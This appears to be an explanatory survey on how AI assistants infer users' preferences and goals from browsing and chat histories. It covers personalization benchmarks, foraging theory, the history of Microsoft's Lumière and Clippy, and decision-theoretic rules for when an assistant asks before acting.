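Language models can often tell what someone was doing in a single session, but finding the right session among many and using it for a new request is harder. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented users, each with the same twelve kinds of preference, such as how they travel, which brands they buy and whether they save products to a cart or a wish list. To create each user's history, a language model carried out one task for each preference on a shopping site, a discussion forum or a map site. The model's instructions stated the preference outright, for example by saying the user preferred driving and then asking for a journey time.

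The 480 test tasks do not state the user's preferences. For example, if the user asks how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building, the agent has to find the session in which this user looked up a driving route, then report the driving time. Half the tasks depend on one preference and half on two.

Shin and colleagues' agent compares the request with screenshots from the user's history and selects the two sessions that match best. A small model, GPT-5-nano, infers a preference from these sessions and describes it, and a larger model uses that description to carry out the task. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro, which performed best of the six larger models.

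| What Gemini-3-Pro had besides the request | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7% |
| A preference inferred from two past sessions | 15.6% |
| A profile that GPT-5 wrote from all the sessions | 17.7% |
| All of the user's true preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the true preference the task needed | 82.9% |

The preferences were usually visible in the sessions. Two people who hadn't worked on the project looked at 60 of them and identified the preference in 86% of cases on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the agent's 15.6%, because the two people were given the right session and didn't have to carry out a task afterwards.

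The history helped because it contained evidence of the user's preferences. When Shin and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Pro the sessions of users with contradictory preferences, its success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no history. But the help was small, and it shrank when a task depended on more than one preference, while planning a trip could easily depend on five. Gemini-3-Pro completed 22.9% of the tasks that depended on one preference and 8.3% of those that depended on two.

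### When the right preference isn't enough

To find out where the agents went wrong, Shin and colleagues also scored whether each agent's behaviour matched the user's preference, regardless of whether it completed the task. A language model judged this from the full record of the agent's actions. For example, an agent that looked up the driving route but never reported the time would match the preference but fail the task.

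The agent's search found the relevant session for 72% of tasks, but Gemini-3-Pro's behaviour matched the preference in only 28%. Most failures therefore came after the search, when GPT-5-nano had to describe the preference and Gemini-3-Pro had to use it. A stronger model than GPT-5-nano might have prevented some of them.

Gemini-3-Pro's behaviour matched the preference in 133 tasks, and it completed 63 of them. In the other 70, the most common problem was failing to stop at the right point (31 tasks), followed by repeating actions without making progress (19) and clicks or other actions that didn't work (15). Shin and colleagues conclude that operating the website is a separate obstacle from inferring the preference.

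That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model completed 83% of all tasks when it knew the preference for certain. Perhaps GPT-5-nano's descriptions were vague even when they were right, or included details that didn't apply. Irrelevant preferences lowered Gemini-3-Pro's success rate from 83% to 68% when it was given all of a user's preferences but needed only one or two. In one task, an agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but also applied an unrelated preference about sorting products and got the wrong answer.

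Some of the matches were probably luck, since a guess between two options will often be right. On tasks that depended on whether the user saved products to a cart or a wish list, the agents' behaviour matched the user's preference 63% of the time, although the search had found the relevant session only 5% of the time.

The agents did best on facts that appear in plain words on the screen. Averaged over three models, their behaviour matched the user's history in 75% of tasks about where the user lived and 70% of those about the user's phone, but in under 4% of those about how the user sorted or filtered products. A sorted page looks much like an unsorted one, so the evidence is mainly which control the user pressed.

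### Turning sessions into memories

*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) built longer histories on live websites for 200 invented users. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, read a short profile of each user and chose websites to suit them. On each site, it looked for a type of task that could express a preference, such as browsing a genre of books and opening one title. It then kept the genre the same for that user and repeated the task five to eight times with different titles, clicking on categories and filters to show the preference.

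The benchmark has 2,524 requests of two kinds. Some depend on a preference, such as a request for a book in the user's usual genre. Others refer to a particular visit, such as a request for the recipe the user looked at last Tuesday.

Yang and colleagues also designed PACMEM, a method that turns these histories into memories an agent can use. It cuts the browsing log wherever the user seems to change activity, then joins related pieces into episodes. Each episode becomes a factual memory with a title, the time, the page addresses and the actions. PACMEM then groups similar episodes, and a language model writes a preference memory describing the pattern in each group, such as a favourite site or genre. When a request arrives, PACMEM retrieves up to six candidates of each kind, a language model scores their relevance, and the agent receives at most three factual memories and four preference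 memories.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3.6-27B on requests that depend on a preference. ReasoningBank is an earlier method that stores general lessons about how to carry out tasks.

| What the agent had besides the request | One website | Two or three websites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 46.5% | 13.7% |
| PACMEM's memories | 53.6% | 25.4% |
| The relevant sessions, unprocessed | 84.5% | 27.1% |

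ReasoningBank tends to keep how the user browsed and drop what they liked, which explains much of PACMEM's lead. But PACMEM loses information too. On a single website, the agent did far better with the unprocessed sessions than with PACMEM, although the experimenters had picked out those sessions and a real assistant would have to find them itself. PACMEM did better on requests about a particular visit. Across several websites, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the unprocessed sessions, probably because each memory keeps the time and address of a visit in a convenient form.

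With PACMEM, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest success rate of any model on single-website preferences, at 62.7%. As in AdaptArena, agents often failed even when they knew the preference. In 62% to 96% of PACMEM's failures, depending on the model, the agent had adequate memories but didn't reach the right page. Today's best models are more capable than those in either study and would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

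But better navigation wouldn't fill in the rest of the trip table. In both benchmarks, an agent succeeds by finding an answer, saving a product or reaching a page, so it never has to weigh a lower price against a change of planes or decide whether it is allowed to pay. Each user also has only one stable preference of each kind, whereas a real traveller might avoid night flights on holiday but take them for work.

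### Histories that are too tidy

A more basic weakness of both benchmarks is that language models produced all the histories, under instructions to display a particular preference. A real person planning a trip might open a hotel listing by mistake, look at a night flight only to compare the price, misread a date, or give up for the evening. Foraging models try to explain this kind of behaviour.

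Yang and colleagues discarded sessions that didn't reach a final page or didn't show the preference. They also drew the gaps between actions at random, from 3 to 15 seconds, so the time spent on a page contains no information about the user. Shin and colleagues kept some sessions in which the model failed at its task, and 13 of their 120 sessions ran to the maximum length. But a language model may get stuck on a web page for different reasons than a person would.

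To check that their histories were realistic, Yang and colleagues compared them with 443,652 sessions by real online shoppers. The median session had nine events in PersonaTrail and eight in the real data, and 73% of PersonaTrail's sessions returned to a page already seen, compared with 71% of the real ones. These are close matches, but Yang and colleagues had first removed single-click visits from the real data, because every PersonaTrail session has a purpose. Some of those visitors had presumably decided that the site wasn't worth their time, so the comparison leaves out many of the departures that a foraging model is meant to predict.

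Revisit rates can also match for different reasons. Over a whole history, 68% of page visits in PersonaTrail were revisits, within the 58% to 81% range found in studies of real users. But an agent that performs the same type of task on the same site five to eight times will revisit many pages, whatever it is trying to find.

Another of Yang and colleagues' tests shows how plainly the invented users display their preferences. They had a program guess a user's preference by picking the user's most frequent click. On single-website requests it was right only 7% of the time, because the most frequent clicks were on things like search buttons and cookie banners. When they also gave it the relevant sessions and the type of preference to look for, it was right 86% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B scored 62% without that help. Yang and colleagues fairly argue that deciding where to look and what to look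 for is itself the inference. But after that, counting clicks was enough, without considering which links the user had passed over or might not have seen.

Direct comparisons also suggest that language models are poor stand-ins for people browsing. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), language models completed more tasks than people, in fewer steps and with fewer detours, while six of the ten people ran into difficulties. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found that simulated shoppers agreed closely with real ones about whether to buy, but the similarity between their sequences of actions averaged only 0.11, where 1 would mean identical.

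Those simulated shoppers explored a wider range of products than people typically do, but *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes agents that tended to settle on an option early, perhaps because their training rewarded finishing in few steps. Prompting these agents with values and preferences made them explore more. Because agents don't all differ from people in the same direction, a designer can't correct a synthetic history just by adding more exploration.

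Synthetic histories can nevertheless look convincing. Yan and colleagues asked ten people to rate the realism of intentions from their phone dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. Real intentions averaged 4.19, and those generated by language models averaged 3.91 or 3.55, depending on whether they were based on a real user's profile. The raters judged whether a person might plausibly want these things, so their scores are weak evidence of whether that person would have misread a link while pursuing them.

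Using invented users avoids the threat to privacy from collecting people's browsing histories, and a researcher who specifies the preference knows the right answer. But tidy histories probably make the agents look better than they would on real ones, because the preference is always present and consistent. They are also a poor test of foraging models, whose main advantage is that they allow for effort, missed links and giving up. Neither study tested a foraging model, and a good score on these histories would mostly show that a foraging model could interpret a language model's browsing.

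Shaikh and colleagues collected recordings of real phone use without asking participants to label anything, because a language model described the actions afterwards. To build a test like AdaptArena from such recordings, researchers would also have to ask participants what they preferred, ideally before any system made its guesses.

### What real computer use reveals

Yan and colleagues came closest to an end-to-end test on real histories. Their agent inferred what a phone user had been doing, predicted what the user would want next, and tried to do it on a simulated phone. The best version succeeded 22.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the prediction with what the user had actually wanted, the success rate rose to 47.6%. The pattern resembles AdaptArena's, though predicting what someone will want next is harder than filling in a missing preference. Knowing what the user wanted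 helped a great deal, but the agent still failed at more than half the tasks.

Other researchers have asked people whether a system's inferences about them are correct. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* describes a system that writes statements about a person, such as that they need to budget, and gives each a confidence level. It read 200 emails from each of 18 people, who judged 76% of the statements they checked to be correct. In a second study, five people let it watch their screens for five days, and judged 79% correct.

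A booking assistant would need those confidence levels to decide when it was safe to act. The study evaluated them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on emails, hardly better than the 0.18 it would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. On screen recordings it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement 50%.

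Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that can spend money, because it would ask some unnecessary questions but make fewer unwanted bookings. The system's confidence scores may still help to rank its beliefs, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. But the system was sometimes overconfident. After one participant received a phishing email, it concluded with fairly high confidence that the email's contents reflected the participant's interests. A page about Lisbon that opened from an advert could mislead a travel assistant in the same way.

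Even a correct statement may not help with the task. The assistant in the second study used its beliefs to suggest things it could do, and participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. In the best case, its beliefs included a participant's budget, roommate and moving date, and it planned the move backwards from that date. That is much closer to identifying a task goal than to identifying what someone searched for. But the five participants were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, so they may have rated generously.

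In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system to infer the motives behind people's behaviour. It combines observations from different days and programs into explanations, then combines those into broader ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated its explanations much deeper than the statements from general user models (1.17 compared with −0.37), but somewhat less accurate (1.30 compared with 1.72). In a separate study with 12 people, an agent that used the explanations proposed actions that better met participants' underlying needs and were just as useful immediately.

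In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) inferred 14 people's long-term goals from a week of their computer use. They argue that more data or a better model can't always settle what a person is aiming for. Someone who looks up schools in an unfamiliar city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. Their system therefore starts with a short questionnaire and lets people rewrite its conclusions, which limit what it can infer later.

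Participants rated the resulting goals 1.25 for accuracy on the same −3 to 3 scale. But people can easily recognise themselves in a broad statement about family or identity. From a user's concern for family, an assistant might infer that the Lisbon trip mattered but still be unable to infer whether to book the night flight.

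## What is left to observe when the assistant does the searching?

When an assistant does the searching, its user makes fewer of the choices between links that a foraging model needs. A chat answer may replace ten links with a paragraph, and a browsing agent may open forty pages that the user never sees. Most of what remains to observe is language, such as prompts and corrections. Users often express their information need more plainly in these messages than through clicks, but the messages seldom involve choosing among visible links.

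### How much of the trail has gone

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% compared with 16%).

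The summaries may not have caused all of this. Google showed them for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types out a full question may want a quick fact and not intend to visit a website.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to remove Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many results pages, for a randomly chosen group of users. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overview was removed. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as you would expect if the overview caused the difference.

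Overviews came up on about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches is roughly 15% of clicks. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked stayed on the website about as long whether or not they had seen an overview. The remaining clicks may therefore mean about the same as they did before overviews. A search without a click is harder to interpret, because the overview may have answered the question.

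Conversations with a chatbot leave less behavior to observe than ordinary searches do. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied people in the US and Britain who had agreed to let software record their browsing and their use of assistants such as ChatGPT. A session ended when a person was inactive for 30 minutes. The table shows where other web activity fell in sessions with an assistant and in the same people's sessions with an ordinary search engine.

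| Other web activity in the session | With an assistant | With a search engine only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterwards | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Before and after, or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

About two-thirds of the assistant sessions still included some browsing, often before the first prompt. An assistant built into the browser could use that earlier trail. But the figures don't show that assistants caused the difference, since people may bring different questions to assistants. Iannelli and Ai, who work for Scrunch AI, didn't publish the size of their panel, and their software didn't record assistant use in phone apps.

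A browsing agent creates a different problem because it leaves its own trail. If the tent owner asks an agent to find a spare pole and it opens six shop websites, the browser's history may show six visits. Anyone who used a foraging model to infer the owner's wants from that history would instead learn how the agent searches. To prevent this, the record would have to show who made each click.

### Foraging in a conversation

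Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, asked how the theory would have to change for chatbots. They had reason to doubt that it would apply unchanged, because earlier research had found that people who use screen readers don't always follow scent. They compared two imaginary people learning about mutual funds, one with a search engine and one with ChatGPT. The search engine user can see other pages to try, while the ChatGPT user gets one answer and can't tell whether a better one was available.

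They call this comparison a thought experiment and drew five sets of hypotheses from it, which they described as preliminary and unverified. A later experiment on a different question is relevant to two of them. For *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose an event from several thousand on Ticketmaster, with a chance of winning tickets to it. Some participants used menus and a search box, some used a chatbot, and some used both.

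| Hypothesis about chatbots | Evidence from Allu and Kagan |
|---|---|
| Specifying what you want takes more effort than on the Web | Writing and waiting took 37% of a chat session and 3% of a session with menus |
| People treat the whole chat as one patch that keeps changing | None |
| Collecting information scattered over several answers takes more effort than on the Web | None |
| People don't see better or more varied alternatives | Chat users searched 1.10 of the three event types on average, and menu users 1.87 |
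| People rely on trust in the chatbot where they would have used scent | None |

The first result is only partial support, because choosing from a menu is easier than thinking of keywords for a search engine. The fourth is stronger. Chat users also searched more often for things that weren't in the catalogue, such as "food related events"; it contained only music, sport, and arts and theatre. Among people with no particular event in mind, those using chat valued their final choice about $16 less than those using menus. People looking for a specific event did equally well with either. No published study appears to have tested the other three hypotheses directly.

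The hypothesis about trust matters most to anyone hoping to replace scent. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that trust is a person's estimate, based on experience and reputation, of what a prompt will get them and how much effort it will take. That could explain why people use a chatbot or how carefully they check its answers. It would be much less useful for inferring their goals, because a tent buyer and someone with a broken tent pole may trust the chatbot equally.

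### Growing information by prompting

*Information Farming* goes further and argues that people are beginning to grow information instead of gathering it. The first prompt is a seed. The user can then ask for more detail (growing), ask for a shorter version (pruning), have errors removed (weeding) or add their own document (fertilising). They can also save a good prompt for reuse.

Studies cited in *Information Farming* found much of this behaviour. People wrote prompts that were longer than search queries and more like instructions, asked for summaries, and checked whether citations existed. The paper's main claim, that farming will increasingly replace foraging, is a hypothesis about the future, though the paper accepts that the two can complement each other. It also predicts that farming will produce more information for less effort. Allu and Kagan's results count against this prediction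 in one setting, since chat users spent about 26% longer on the task and those who were exploring ended up with events they valued less. But choosing a night out is very different from writing a literature review, the main example in *Information Farming*, where a chatbot can save hours of reading and formatting.

The larger difficulty in inferring goals is that farming has no forward model. *Information Farming* does not give the probability that a person with a certain goal will prune or weed an answer, so it cannot be used to infer the goal from those actions. Its labels could still help a designer decide what to record. For example, "remove the tents over £200" reveals a limit on price, but "make it shorter" reveals only how much the person wants to read.

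### The signals that remain

Chat removes some evidence about the user and adds some. A scent model can describe only part of what is left:

| Signal | What it may reveal | Is it a choice a scent model could describe? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The information need, often stated outright | No, because the person composes it |
| Typed follow-up question | What the last answer lacked, or a new goal | Only the decision to continue, as staying in a patch |
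| Suggested follow-up, clicked | Which direction looked most useful | Yes |
| Edit to the assistant's work | What the person wants the result to be like | No |
| Interruption | That the agent seemed to be going wrong or taking too long | Partly, as leaving a patch |
| Source opened | A need for more detail, or doubt about the answer | Yes, if the goals include checking |
| Acceptance | That the result was good enough | Yes, if the person saw several options |

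A prompt can be much better evidence of an information need than a click. In the earlier example, a click on "Tents and spare parts" favoured buying by 3.3 to 1. Suppose the person instead types "how do I splint a broken tent pole", which someone who wants a repair is 200 times as likely to type as someone who wants a new tent. That prompt is stronger evidence than four such clicks. To use that evidence, the assistant needs a model of what people with each goal would say, which a language model can provide but a theory of scent can't.

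Trade-offs are harder to infer from a prompt than from the flights a person opens and skips. If a traveller asks an agent for "a good flight to Lisbon" and it returns only a direct one for £240, accepting it shows that £240 was tolerable, but not whether they would have preferred to save £50 by changing planes. Allu and Kagan's experiment adds another reason for caution, since people ask for what they believe exists. A user who never mentions theatre may not know the catalogue has any.

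Interrupting an agent resembles leaving a patch, but the person is judging the agent's progress, perhaps from a short status message. Someone might stop an agent because it opened the wrong airline's website, or because they needed to use the computer. A patch model of interruptions would need to include what the person could see at that moment and what else they could have done with the time.

Opened sources are the closest thing to the old search trail, since the person sees several link titles and picks one. But they are scarce, and links inside AI Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen. People may also check information less when they use a chatbot. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people using ChatGPT to learn about a topic reported 43 instances of filtering or assessing information, compared with 125 among people using Google.

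An unopened source isn't proof of trust either. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind users, who found that unreliable AI answers gave them more to verify. The paper also cites research in which blind people took about 106 seconds to get through search results that took sighted people 36. Someone who needs that long to check may doubt an answer and still not open the source. A foraging model includes effort, so it could allow for this if the designer sets the effort for that user rather than for an average one.

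*NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting users correct each stage of an AI search, for example by changing the list of sub-questions or rating the documents. The paper points out that a thumbs-down on an answer doesn't show whether the system misunderstood the question, found the wrong documents or summarised them badly. For people who don't want to make corrections, a simulated user trained on their past behaviour would give the feedback. The paper doesn't test this proposal. Corrections to the sub-questions would be excellent evidence of what a person wants to know, but the simulated user's feedback would add no new evidence, because it can only repeat what the system has already inferred about the person.

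### Learning from options the assistant chose

A similar problem arises when a real person chooses from options that the assistant selected. Suppose the assistant believes that a traveller prefers direct flights, so it offers three direct flights, and the traveller picks one. If it counts this choice as evidence for the preference, it will become surer with every trip, even though the traveller was never offered a connecting flight. SNIF-ACT's choice rule avoids this mistake by comparing the chosen option only with the others on offer. Under this rule, a choice among three direct flights is no evidence of whether the traveller minds changing planes, so the assistant still doesn't learn whether its belief is true.

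Offering an alternative helps, but the order and wording can still favour the assistant's guess, much as a site designer's wording affects clicks. Suppose a traveller prefers the cheaper flight. On each of ten trips, the assistant offers a direct flight and a cheaper one with a change, listing first the one it thinks the traveller prefers. The cheaper flight has an appeal of 3 and the direct flight 1, but whichever comes first gains 2 because the traveller trusts the assistant's judgement. When the direct flight comes first, both have an appeal of 3, so with τ = 1 the traveller picks the direct flight half the time.

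The assistant doesn't account for the effect of order, so it treats each choice of the direct flight as evidence of about 7.4 to 1 that the traveller prefers direct flights. If it starts 70% sure of that preference, there is about a 25% chance that it will still believe in it after ten trips. In most of those cases it will be more than 99% sure.

If the assistant puts the two flights in random order each time, the chance that it still has the wrong belief after ten trips falls to about 9%. The traveller now picks the cheaper flight 74% of the time, and the effect of order tends to cancel out. With enough trips or travellers, a designer could also measure that effect and correct for it, as Ursu did with Expedia's hotels. Agarwal and Sen used the same principle when they randomly removed the overview, which separated its effect on clicks from differences in what people were searching for.

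Random order can lead people to choose options they like less. A traveller who prefers direct flights, and trusts the assistant just as much, would pick one 98% of the time if it always came first but only 74% of the time in random order. Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing learning against immediate results, reduces this problem by experimenting mainly when the system is unsure. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search agent can use it to choose which list of documents to read from next. The agent draws a plausible value for each list from its current beliefs and reads from the list with the highest draw. In the flight example, an assistant that was 70% sure the traveller preferred direct flights would put the direct flight first 70% of the time. But if it had become 99% sure of the wrong answer,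 it would hardly ever try the other order, so a designer might keep a small amount of random variation permanently.

Changing the order of three direct flights would still reveal nothing about how the person feels about changing planes, so the assistant sometimes has to include an option it expects the person to reject. It could also vary how it describes each option, since an enthusiastic description can have the same effect as a place at the top of the list.

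What an assistant shows can also affect what people ask next, so even their prompts aren't fully independent evidence of what they want. In *MetaCues* (2026), a study with 146 participants, adding cues to an AI search tool made people's queries more varied on one of two topics. The cues didn't significantly change how many sources people clicked.

### When the agent is the forager

Foraging theory can also guide an agent's own search. *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) applies it to collecting web pages on a theme, such as colleges that run an autism support programme. The user describes what belongs in the collection, and the system has to decide how long to explore one part of the Web before trying another.

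In PatchScout, a patch is the set of results from one search query, together with the pages that can be reached from them in a few clicks. If every page has eight links, ten results lead to about 5,850 pages within three clicks. One part of the system estimates each unopened link's scent, which is the probability that it leads to a relevant page. Another part checks whether each opened page belongs in the collection. Under one version of the leaving rule, the system writes a new query when the share of relevant pages in the current patch falls below the average for earlier patches. For example, it leaves a patch where it has found three relevant pages in ten steps if earlier patches averaged four in ten.

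On four topics, PatchScout found more relevant pages, from more websites, than conventional crawlers and other AI research agents did. It also found 102 entities that an existing social science collection had missed. These results suggest that the theory's rules work well for searching.

The user tells PatchScout what to look for, so it isn't evidence that foraging theory can reveal what a user wants. Its scent scores estimate whether a page matches the user's description, and West and Dragut wrote the rule for when it leaves a patch. Using a foraging model to infer a goal from PatchScout's clicks would at best recover the description the user typed. If the user had described the wrong thing, say colleges with any disability service when they needed autism programmes, better foraging would only fill the collection with the wrong pages more quickly.

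## How could an assistant use a foraging model, and when should it ask instead?

An assistant could use a foraging model to interpret a user's clicks as evidence of their goal, combine that evidence with what the user says, and ask a question when the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious.

### From browsing to a decision

Suppose the person with the tent pages has an assistant that uses the method outlined earlier. A language model proposes possible goals and rates each link for each goal, and the designer adds "something else" to the list. A foraging model such as SNIF-ACT 2.0 turns the ratings into probabilities that the person will click, read on or go back. After every action, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

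The assistant can use what the person says to update the same probabilities. In the earlier example, a click on "Tents and spare parts" gave "buy" a probability of 0.76. If the person then types the question about splinting a broken pole, which favours repair by 200 to 1, the probability of "buy" falls below 0.02. This calculation treats the click and the message as independent evidence, so it would overstate the evidence for repair if the page they had just opened had suggested the question. The assistant uses the updated probabilities to decide whether to act, ask or wait.

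The closest existing system is REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It uses a language model to generate guesses about what the user might want, score how well each guess fits the conversation, and simulate answers to possible questions. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of unfamiliar users, compared with about 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it used about a fifth as many questions. But a program played the users, and REVOIR doesn't observe clicks.

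*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a system in which Microsoft researchers had combined actions with words in the 1990s. The table shows how much of the design remains to be built.

| Part of the design | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing goals | REVOIR and GOOD do this from conversation | Keeping a weighted list of goals while someone browses |
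| Scoring scent | SNIF-ACT uses word associations | Having a language model score each link under each goal |
| Predicting clicks and departures | SNIF-ACT does this for known goals | Using its probabilities to infer unknown goals |
| Adding what the user says | Lumière combined words with actions in Excel | Combining words with a foraging model |
| Acting, asking or waiting | REVOIR chooses between acting and asking | Making the choice from browsing evidence |

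### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft began Lumière in 1993 to work out what people using its software were trying to do and whether they wanted help. In early studies, experts in another room watched people use Excel and typed advice, which the participants believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often recognise a goal, but they were usually unsure. Their bad advice misled people, who took it seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts saw this and concluded that the advice had been right. An assistant that counts clicks on its own suggestions as evidence that they were right would make the same mistake.

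Some of the behaviour that the prototype used as evidence resembled foraging. Searching through several menus suggested that the person couldn't find something, and closing a dialog box straight after opening it suggested that it wasn't what they wanted. Experts estimated how likely each sign was given each goal, for about 40 kinds of problem in Excel. Older actions counted for less, and in some cases their weight halved after every set number of later actions. If the person typed a question, the program calculated a separate set of probabilities from its words and multiplied the two sets together, with weights.

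Lumière also estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. It offered unrequested help only when that probability exceeded a threshold, which the user could adjust with a slider. The help appeared in a small window that closed with an apology if the user ignored it. Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often the prototype inferred the right goal.

Microsoft's Office Assistant, released in 1997 with an animated paperclip as its default character, kept only part of this. It covered thousands of goals but considered just a few recent actions, kept no lasting profile of the user, and didn't combine actions with words. It also dropped the probability threshold, so the Bayesian part ran only when someone asked for help. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team used simple rules to offer unrequested tips, and that the researchers had worried this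 would distract people.

Clippy's best-known rule made it remark that users seemed to be writing a letter when they typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return. An insider's memoir, Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, calls this the main mistake. But it disputes the researchers' view that Office should have used more of their technology, and says the Bayesian approach was inadequate for a product with so many commands. Microsoft stopped turning Clippy on by default in April 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026), and removed it in Office 2007, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*

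Neither account shows whether Lumière's threshold would have worked, because Office 97 shipped without it. The letter rule was probably right about the goal most of the time, since someone who types "Dear Anna" is usually writing a letter, but few of those people needed help. An assistant therefore has to consider how useful its help would be, as well as whether it has inferred the right goal.

### When a question is worth its cost

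Suppose the assistant gives its favoured goal a probability of p. Success is worth b, an error loses l, and a question costs c in time and annoyance. Assume for now that the assistant always succeeds after asking. The two options are then worth:

- Acting now: pb − (1 − p)l
- Asking first: b − c

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the assistant should act without asking only when

(1 − p)(b + l) < c

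The left side is the chance of being wrong times the difference between success and failure. Solving for p gives a threshold of 1 − c/(b + l).

With b = 10 and c = 3, the threshold is 0.70 if an error causes no loss, as when the person can ignore an unwanted price table. It rises to 0.90 if an error causes a loss of 20, perhaps because the assistant has bought a tent that the shop won't take back. The earlier inversion gave "buy" a probability of 0.76 if the person had seen the link to the repair guide and 0.52 if they hadn't.

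| Probability of "buy" | Loss from an error | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 | 7.6 | 7 | Act |
| 0.76 | 20 | 2.8 | 7 | Ask |
| 0.52 | 0 | 5.2 | 7 | Ask |
| 0.52 | 20 | −4.4 | 7 | Ask |

When errors are harmless, the right choice depends on whether the person saw a particular link, and a foraging model could help by estimating how likely that is. When errors are serious, the assistant should ask regardless of the model's estimate.

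The rule is a special case of the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. The value of a question is how much hearing the answer is expected to improve the assistant's result, compared with acting now. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate this value for each possible question and ask only when it outweighed the burden of asking. In one test, the model saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and could ask questions before predicting the next choice. Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking until the model's confidence passed a hand-tuned threshold.

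Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with an adapted version of the method in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. In simulated customer service, it earned slightly less reward than letting agents ask freely (47.4 compared with 49.4 out of 100), and a language model rated its questions as less worthwhile. A simple limit of one to three questions kept 86% to 94% of the reward from unlimited asking and reduced the burden on the user's attention by 36% to 73%. Calculating the value of a question depends on good estimates, and a simple limit can work well when the estimates are poor.

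A question may also fail to produce a useful answer. If the assistant succeeds with probability s after asking, it should act at once when (s − p)(b + l) is less than c. With s = 0.95 and a loss of 20, the threshold for p falls from 0.90 to 0.85. For a shopper who has no view yet on tunnel tents, s may be no higher than p, in which case asking would waste time and showing a few examples would help more.

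Asking can be worthwhile even when the assistant is almost certain of the user's goal. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value if the answer wouldn't change the assistant's beliefs, what it is authorized to do, or the value of its actions. An assistant that is 99% sure its user wants the £240 flight may still need to ask before paying, because the user's answer can authorize the payment.

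The assistant must also decide whether to offer help at all. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), uses two thresholds to decide this in LookOut, a program that read people's email and offered to schedule meetings. Suppose help is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if they don't, asking first subtracts 3 in either case, and waiting is worth 0. The assistant should wait if the probability that the person wants help is below 0.30, ask if it is between 0.30 and 0.85, and act if it is higher.

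No single set of thresholds will suit everyone, because the burden of a question depends on who is answering. *LHAW* (2026), a set of tests with incomplete instructions, compared agents that could ask a supervisor with agents told that the user was a busy executive. With the executive, the agents completed less of the work (56% compared with 64.9%) but gained more from each question.

Language models can't yet reliably judge when to ask a question unaided. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that three models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but the signal was too weak to trigger questions reliably. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for fewer clarifications when given more time to reason. Both results favour explicitly calculating the value of a question.

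### When the user knows the assistant is watching

The foraging experiments studied people who clicked links to find things for themselves. Someone who knows that an assistant is learning from their clicks may also click to tell the assistant something. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as what researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the machine share a reward that depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal, so the machine has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it.

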